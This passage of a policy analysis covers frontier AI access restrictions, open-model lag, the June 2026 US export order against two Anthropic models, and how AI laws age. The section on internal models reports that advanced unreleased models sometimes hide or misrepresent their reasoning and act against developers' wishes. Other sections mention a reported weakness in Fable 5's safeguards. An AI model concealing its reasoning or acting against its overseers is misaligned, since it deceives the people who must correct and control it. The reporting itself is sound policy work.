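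The EU gives the provider clearer grounds for a decision and a formal procedure, while the US can act before anyone outside the company has the model. Withdrawing a model in the EU would not remove it from other markets. If the provider had published the weights, it could take down its own copy, but Europeans could keep using copies they had already downloaded or download new ones from abroad.

### How long a restriction matters

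Restricting access to one model can keep an ability from the general public only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Researchers estimate this delay by measuring how much earlier closed models reached the same scores as a given open model.

If L is the usual lag and A is the time since a closed model with the ability was first released, a restriction will stay effective for about L − A. For a new model, A is zero. The table applies this to a model released in early December 2026 and restricted immediately.

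| Estimate | What it measures | Lag | Open match expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | April 2027 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | April to July 2027 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | June to July 2027 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private tests | 8 to 10 months | August to October 2027 |

Epoch AI's October figure is the most recent and covers the ability that most worries the American government. By that figure, a restriction begun today would help for six or seven months if the model were brand new, and for less time if it were older. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, so an open model should match it in January or February 2027, and restricting it now would help for only a month or two.

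AISI's range comes from testing GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The American testing centre CAISI also found the two models similar in hacking ability. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so its results suggest that open models are catching up, although its tests differ from Epoch AI's.

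The estimate in *How far behind are open models?* is longer because it comes from tests whose questions are not public. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and on those the lag in the same analysis was only four to six months.

The average lag between closed and open models may be a poor guide after a sudden jump in capability. Mythos Preview came out in early April 2026, so with a lag of six to seven months, an open model would match it in October or November. But if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open models kept to their old pace, none would match it until May or June 2027. AISI likewise warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps it saw in April.

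Withholding a model may also lengthen the lag. Developers of open models can't distil a model they can't use, and the measured lags mostly come from closed models that rivals could use. Strict vetting could therefore delay rivals for longer than the lags in the table, though they can still make the same advance independently.

Once an open model matches a restricted one, criminals still face practical barriers for a while, because they have to rent or buy the right chips and set the model up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip match frontier performance within a year, so the hardware barrier doesn't last long. Running costs are already low. AISI estimates that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

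### Stolen weights and foreign providers

Theft can end a restriction sooner. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at one terabyte, which would take just over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The thieves would get the model without its filters or identity checks, and the provider could not switch off their copy. They might at first be the only outsiders with the model, which is better than open release as long as they don't share it. But a government might not learn of the theft in time to warn anyone.

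Foreign companies can offer similar abilities. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, doesn't need the US government's permission to publish weights. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks on software. A government could stop American cloud companies from hosting such a model, but this would do little to stop a criminal from running it in another country.

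The White House framework reportedly doesn't cover open-source models so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). If so, it delays American models that companies can monitor and withdraw, but not open models, which companies can't monitor or withdraw once they're released. Extending the framework to American open models would close part of this gap. But the most capable open models AISI tested were Chinese, so the lag depends heavily on whether a few Chinese companies keep publishing their best models.

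### Models that stay inside the company

Release rules apply when a company gives a model to outsiders. In November 2026, Mills reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the companies, many employees no longer believe that these models can be released safely, and some want the companies to stop training new ones entirely.

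Others suggest that companies keep future frontier models for internal use and sell the results of the models' work in science or business. Outsiders couldn't use such a model to plan an attack, and rivals couldn't train on its answers. But employees could still misuse it, thieves could take the weights, and the model could act against its developers' wishes.

This last danger has already led to incidents, so keeping a model from customers does not ensure that the company can control it. Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious safety failures to unreleased models, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Researchers also told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning.

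The American review window wouldn't help, because it opens only when a developer prepares to share a model with partners. A tougher release rule could make the problem worse by giving companies a reason to keep their strongest models internal for longer. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither answer gives outsiders a way to check how the companies' staff use the models before release.

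### What the delay buys, and who pays for it

A delay of six or seven months gives a large software company time to find and fix many flaws, but it is less useful to an organisation that installs updates once a year. According to The Next Web, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. This is an argument for giving defenders more time, but also for helping hospitals update faster so that the same delay protects them better.

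The 30-day review takes up about 15% of a lag of six to seven months. The 90 days in the original draft would have taken up nearly half. Thirty days may be enough to test a model and warn the makers of the most important software, but not for all of that software's users to install the fixes.

Restrictions also take tools away from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit. The example does show that an open model can be useful in an emergency, when a defender may have no time to apply for vetted access. Restrictions also hinder outside researchers, who can't look for weaknesses in a model they aren't allowed to use. AISI notes that some safety research needs the weights themselves.

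Officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the framework's preview, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026). A start-up that hasn't seen the rules would have to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing how hard it would be, a problem that Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* also raises. Large companies can prepare for the tests and plan a launch around them.

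On 9 September, 28 groups asked President Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing it only with the largest companies could strengthen their hold on the market and help them shape the rules in their favour. The signatories, who included the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, accepted that the government might have to keep some parts secret.

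Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) also reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government, even an American ally, would count as a trusted partner. Allies benefit when an American company fixes a product they also use. But nobody would check a tax system that a European government wrote for itself unless that government or its contractors also got access. Glasswing's expansion abroad reduces this problem, though it leaves a private American company to choose which foreign organisations to protect.

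An expiry date would limit these drawbacks. A restriction on a hacking ability could lapse after seven months unless officials showed that no open model had the same ability. AISI and Epoch AI already compare open and closed models, but someone would have to repeat the comparison for each restricted ability. An open model can match a closed one at finding security flaws but still be much worse at exploiting them.

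## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to a finished AI model, for the first time according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026). The order lasted 18 days and cut off all users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Americans.

### From launch to shutdown

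Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. A person close to the company, cited in Freifeld's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

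Researchers at Amazon then reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to provide either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered a customer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

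Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer against the government. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, says that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic objects in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials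 had offered only verbal evidence.

Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could reproduce the results Fable 5 gave in Amazon's tests. It also says CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the original safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the order. However, most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government hasn't published its own.

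### Partial access, and a request to OpenAI

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of Anthropic and of those companies and agencies could also use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of recipients "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

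Fable 5 stayed blocked, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of approved users more than Anthropic's filters.

On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports around 20 approved organisations.

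OpenAI complied, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It had rated the model below its Critical level for hacking, so officials were asking for more caution than OpenAI's own framework required.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The White House cleared OpenAI's model in early July, and OpenAI set its general release for 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

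| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Method | Licence requirement, backed by criminal penalties | Request |
| Who had access in the meantime | Nobody for two weeks, then over 100 US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 organisations |
| General access | 1 July (Fable 5 only) | 9 July |

### How one letter could stop a model

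The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government require licences for exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also licenses chip exports, applies the Act through regulations. It normally publishes a list of which items need a licence for export to which countries.

BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for certain exports by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a public rule. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the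 world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

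Neither fits the order well. The regulation is tied to particular countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons. The Act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

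The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats the designs as exported to India. The rule doesn't cover releases to American citizens or permanent residents.

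All this could apply to Fable 5 only if the model counted as controlled technology and letting someone use it counted as an export. Mayer Brown calls both claims novel.

### Is using a model an export?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating the use of a hosted model as a release of its technology is "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code.

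BIS had also said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still on the BIS website in June. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. This is only modest evidence, since Congress sometimes confirms a power an agency already has.

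The Harvard essay predicts Commerce will argue that access to a model is effectively a release, because a foreign developer can use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities from its answers. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign companies do this.

The essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If giving a foreigner object code isn't a release, it's hard to see why giving a foreigner a model's answers would be.

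The strongest argument for the government, which Rozenshtein offers, is based on what the model writes, so it doesn't depend on treating access as a release of the model. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. If Fable 5 gave someone in Moscow instructions for building such a tool, the instructions could count as technology, and they would have crossed the border even though the weights had not.

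But it supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Most answers, such as help with French homework, contain nothing that BIS controls. To justify blocking them all, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides dispute. According to the Harvard essay, the letter also targeted the models rather than their answers, and didn't identify the controlled items those answers might help someone make.

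In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless defends the order's breadth as a precaution, arguing that if officials think foreigners could unlock dangerous hacking abilities, the conservative course is to stop the exports first and settle the technical merits later. That is a good argument for a suspension of a few days while experts examine the evidence. It weakens as the suspension continues, and Lutnick's letter set no deadline for a decision.

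Controlling only the weights would have had a stronger legal basis. But Rozenshtein points out that this would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users, and might have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Sanctions law might have offered another route, since the Treasury already restricts some cloud services for Russia. But that law exempts "informational materials" and has no direct equivalent of the single-company letter.

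### Free speech and retaliation

EFF, a digital rights group, objects to the order on free-speech grounds. In the 1990s it challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. It argues that people need access to AI models to express themselves, and that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards.

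The encryption cases are an imperfect precedent because they protected people who wanted to publish software, whereas Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells access to a service. The free-speech argument is stronger for the answers that users receive, because those are text that people read and share. A customer argued in a lawsuit that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, but no court ruled on this.

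EFF also sees the order as part of a campaign against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That case didn't concern the export order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon was right to cut ties with Anthropic.

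The restriction on GPT-5.6 is evidence against retaliation, because it shows that officials were also worried about a rival's model. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. But OpenAI got a request before its model launched, whereas Anthropic got an order after launch. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused an earlier request, that refusal could explain the difference without any political motive.

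### Speed at the expense of everything else

The order shows how quickly a government can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic complied within hours, while the EU's usual step-by-step procedure takes far longer. But the speed left little time to contest the decision. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. The House members had asked for answers by 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown.

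The order was much broader than its stated purpose. Lutnick was worried about foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic says the recall affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A provider can restrict access by nationality only if it knows its customers' nationalities. Better identity checks would have let Americans keep using Fable 5, but they would also make a similar order easier to issue because it would anger fewer people at home.

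Those who lost access included cyber defenders, the people the government most wanted to help. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt them. Epoch AI estimated in October that restricted access gives defenders a head start of six to seven months, and the 18-day shutdown used up about a tenth of that.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a standard process for assessing such risks. A regulator with more options could, for example, have given Anthropic three days to improve its filters, or blocked only requests about computer security.

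The public learned of the order from Anthropic, and could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Even then, it was hard to know what other developers should do to avoid the same treatment. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests that officials might have been using. A model fails the first if it gives an adversary something new, and the second if it has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too.

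Anthropic's evidence about other models would have been a strong defence under the first test but irrelevant under the second, which could put most frontier models at risk of an order. Hoefer sees merit in the second test, because a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act too late. The second test is also easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do. He worries that agencies will gradually adopt it for that reason, without announcing the choice.

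Anthropic could restore Fable 5 within a day of getting permission, but lost trust is harder to restore. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict American controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June records three commitments. Anthropic must look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

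Anthropic said it will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also said its staff will work alongside government testers, and that it will share threat reports before publishing them and set aside computing power for government research.

The company had also trained a new filter for Fable 5, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers bear some of the burden of the settlement.

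Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating weaknesses in safeguards. Ratings would depend on how much a weakness adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. A shared scale might have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's report was. But the companies writing it also sell AI models, so they have a reason to set a high threshold for withdrawing one.

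Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic therefore has a strong incentive to cooperate with requests that go beyond the written commitments.

### Since July

Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court has decided whether using a hosted model is an export. No similar order against another model had become public by early December. But Commerce doesn't publish these letters, and a company that received one might not announce it, although Anthropic did.

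The government's later export rules don't settle the question either. The November rule on renting chips abroad controls remote access by attaching conditions to the chips and servers, which companies do export, so BIS didn't have to claim that access was itself an export. The same rule removed AI model weights from the export control list, as Morrison Foerster notes, though BIS had already stopped enforcing that control before the June order.

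Mayer Brown suggested in June that BIS could instead put models with specified technical abilities into a temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers would then at least know which abilities required a licence. Anthropic wants to go further and have Congress write rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, which Amodei had called for in an essay days before the order.

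The bills now before Congress would create such a power, but none has passed. Commerce could therefore send another letter at any time on the same untested legal theory. The developer would probably comply first and argue afterwards, since breaking export law can lead to prison.

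## How the rules themselves go out of date and can be updated

The order against Fable 5 took effect within hours because it relied on a 2018 law that Congress hadn't written with AI models in mind. Laws written for frontier AI take much longer to put in place, and some haven't lasted long.

### Legal time and technical time

| Rule | Proposed | In force | Proposal to force | First repeal or change | Time in force by then |
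|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 months | Amended July 2026 | 24 months |
| US Executive Order 14110 | No public proposal | October 2023 | None | Revoked January 2025 | 15 months |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | None by December 2026 | 11 months so far |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations. The rules took effect in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

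President Biden's order needed no vote in Congress. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers, and the reporting duty lasted only about a year.

California took almost two years to get a frontier AI law into force, counting from the introduction of SB 1047, which was vetoed. SB 53 was the state's second attempt, so its own timeline makes the process look quicker than it was.

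OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, then GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra in November, or about one model every two months. Anthropic released Fable 5 two months after Mythos Preview. At that pace, a company would release about 20 models in the time the AI Act took to go from proposal to entry into force, and six in the time SB 53 took. Many releases are small improvements, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK institute's hardest hacking range in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

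### Europe moves its own deadlines

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" uses before they began to apply. These uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. Euronews (2025) reported on 19 November 2025 that the Commission wanted to move the start of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was that many of the technical standards and guidelines companies were supposed to receive beforehand weren't ready.

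The change became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that, from 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

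The timetable for the frontier model rules did not change. According to ComplexDiscovery, the AI Office's full enforcement role was still due to start on 2 August 2026.

The amendment came into force eight months after it was proposed, about a fifth of the time the original Act took. The EU can therefore change a law fairly fast, at least when a deadline is close and the change gives companies more time. A proposal to tighten the Act would probably meet more resistance. Even this extension left banks that use AI to assess loans unsure of their deadline until the Council gave final approval on 29 June, five weeks before the duties were due to begin.

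### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma: while a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

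A simpler difficulty is that technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem". *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with digital copying of music. The Act was written for dedicated recording machines, but people soon began copying music on personal computers instead.

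Faster legislation would help with the pacing problem but not with Collingridge's dilemma, because a legislature that acted sooner would know even less about the technology's effects. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct.

Governments could try to avoid the dilemma by relying on forecasts. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

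A law timed to start when experts expect a danger would therefore probably have started late. SAFE AI's 18-month delay is as long as the whole period Todd scored. His evidence covers only one period of fast progress, and predicting a test score isn't the same as predicting harm. But experts have made the same mistake with solar power. Winter and Bullock point out that the International Energy Agency kept predicting it would level off while the industry grew by about 25% a year.

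### Letting an agency move the threshold

A legislature can write a threshold into law or let an agency set it. The agency can then change the threshold by publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing a final rule, without a new vote in the legislature. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold this way, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. California's legislature kept for itself the power to change SB 53's definitions.

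In its final form, SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock observe that California would have needed a new bill to change the cut-off. They add that an earlier version had a definition that was easier to update, and that legislators probably added the fixed sum to assure start-ups that the law would never reach them.

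Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, worry that if agencies can update a law's scope, companies may face sudden changes, and the agency may extend the law far beyond its original purpose or lack the knowledge to update it well. They suggest reviews at predictable intervals, a named body with enough experts, and a clause that limits what any update may cover. For example, the clause could restrict the law to "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" and to models that substantially increase the risk of a named harm.

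The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have let a new Under Secretary of Commerce "increase" its thresholds by rule, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary mentions no power to lower them. The Under Secretary could have used this power to stop covering ordinary models as compute got cheaper, but not to cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

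Sometimes a metric becomes outdated, and adjusting its threshold doesn't help. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace the metric as well. The AI Act only partly allows this. The Commission can revise how it identifies the most powerful models, but it must still regulate models rather than the companies behind them. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has made a new one subject to separate obligations.

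The US Supreme Court has recently made it harder for Congress to hand such decisions to agencies, so a developer that disliked a new threshold could challenge it in court.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier

Kumar and Manning's moving threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, so it rises automatically as runs get bigger.

The difficulty with setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run is that one company's duties depend on what other companies do. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the law covers a company that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. If a rival then finishes a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the first company's duties end, although its model is as dangerous as before.

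The regulator also has to know the size of the largest training run. Companies don't publish this for their leading models, and the largest run may have produced a model that only the company's staff use. A regulator could require companies to report the figures confidentially and announce a new threshold once a year, which would give developers time to plan.

Arnold and Bernardo's clause uses a relative test based on ability, so a small model that was the best in the world at designing viruses could be covered even if its training compute was far below the frontier. They also suggest letting a developer ask for an exemption from the law once its model has been in use for months without materially adding to a particular risk. This would be safer than exempting older models automatically, because somebody would have to look at the evidence first.

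### Using a company's spending as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these updates by regulating companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

The paper compares AI developers with banks. A drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight if its procedures fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A hosted AI model is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on the developer's security, monitoring and staff as well as on the model itself.

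A spending test also avoids some hard questions about counting compute. If a training run fails and the company restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning from its customers, is it still in training? If a regulated model produces a much more efficient design, does the law cover a small model that a company builds using that design? Two states with the same compute threshold could answer these questions differently, so a model could be regulated in one and not the other.

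Capability triggers have a different weakness, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider perverse. If finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. A company already covered because of its spending doesn't have that reason.

However, lawmakers have to define spending too. A large technology firm might record the same engineer's salary under AI research or under its search engine. It might also move the work to a subsidiary, which is why the July version of the FRONTIER Act counted spending by affiliates. That bill combined the two approaches. Developers took on the basic duties if they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and higher tiers depended on revenue and on AI spending over the previous 36 months.

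| Tier in the July FRONTIER Act | Revenue above | AI spending over 36 months | Added duties include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework and annual compliance audit |
| Very large | $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

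The second tier would include a company that spent an average of $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure.

In April 2025, Arnold and Bernardo still preferred compute to company size as a trigger for regulation, as long as laws combined it with other measures such as capability tests. They thought compute was clearer and tracked risk better. A spending trigger will probably need fewer changes, but it applies to whichever companies are at the frontier, not to a particular danger. If the cost of reaching a given ability fell threefold a year, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years, and a company with no other projects would be well below the spending threshold.

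### Expiry dates and emergency powers

A rule with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. Expiry dates suit emergency orders, which officials have to issue before they have all the evidence.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how the two can work together. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

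Anthropic had none of these protections in June 2026, when Lutnick's letter set no end date. But the time limits still favor the government. A provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, slightly longer than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer under a temporary order that long could lose its place at the frontier.

Expiry dates are riskier for whole laws, because a legislature may let a useful law lapse by failing to act. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. That July, a federal programme that set security standards for chemical plants expired because Congress hadn't renewed it. A law on frontier AI could end the same way even if most legislators supported it. Legislators could avoid this by requiring a review and keeping the law in force until they change it, but that would also make the review easier to ignore.

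### Building capacity before imposing rules

Winter and Bullock propose what they call "radical optionality", in which a government would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend heavily on its ability to regulate well later. It would collect confidential reports from developers, test models, protect whistleblowers, set security standards and hire more experts than it currently needs. It could also keep a reserve of specialists from private companies to call on in an emergency.

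They reject leaving AI to the market, because a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. They also reject detailed rules written far in advance, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Both are reasons for governments to prepare. An agency can't hire and train a team in the week it discovers a danger, and an unprepared government may respond too harshly or regulate the wrong thing.

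Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable, given what is at stake. Their argument can justify any one measure, but it helps less in choosing between measures, since good evaluators and legislators' attention are both limited. Still, CAISI's budget is so small, at $10 million a year, that governments are far from having to choose.

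A harder problem is deciding when preparation should end. In their April 2026 essay, Winter and Bullock propose regulating once it becomes clear that regulation is needed, but people disagree about when that is. By September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories were telling the Senate that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts had made the danger clear and that binding standards were due.

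One of the essay's suggestions, the "if-then" rule, would reduce this problem. Legislators agree on a duty now, and it takes effect only if a stated event occurs. For example, a law could require government approval for new models once any model had taken over a well-defended test network without help. Legislators would have to agree on the event beforehand, when they know less, but they wouldn't have to start negotiating after it happened.

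### Arbitrary use

Flexible powers make it easier for officials to treat companies unfairly. An agency that can redefine "frontier model" could write the definition to cover a company that the president dislikes. Even if the agency is honest, flexible rules make planning harder, since a start-up can't know whether today's rules will still apply when its model is ready. Agencies are also less accountable to voters than legislatures.

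Winter and Bullock accept much of this. They decided against recommending broader emergency powers, partly because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to be punishing a company for its position in a contract negotiation by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. But they note that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. They reply that most of their proposals are hard to abuse, and that an agency that is good at testing models can protect people without gaining much power to threaten them.

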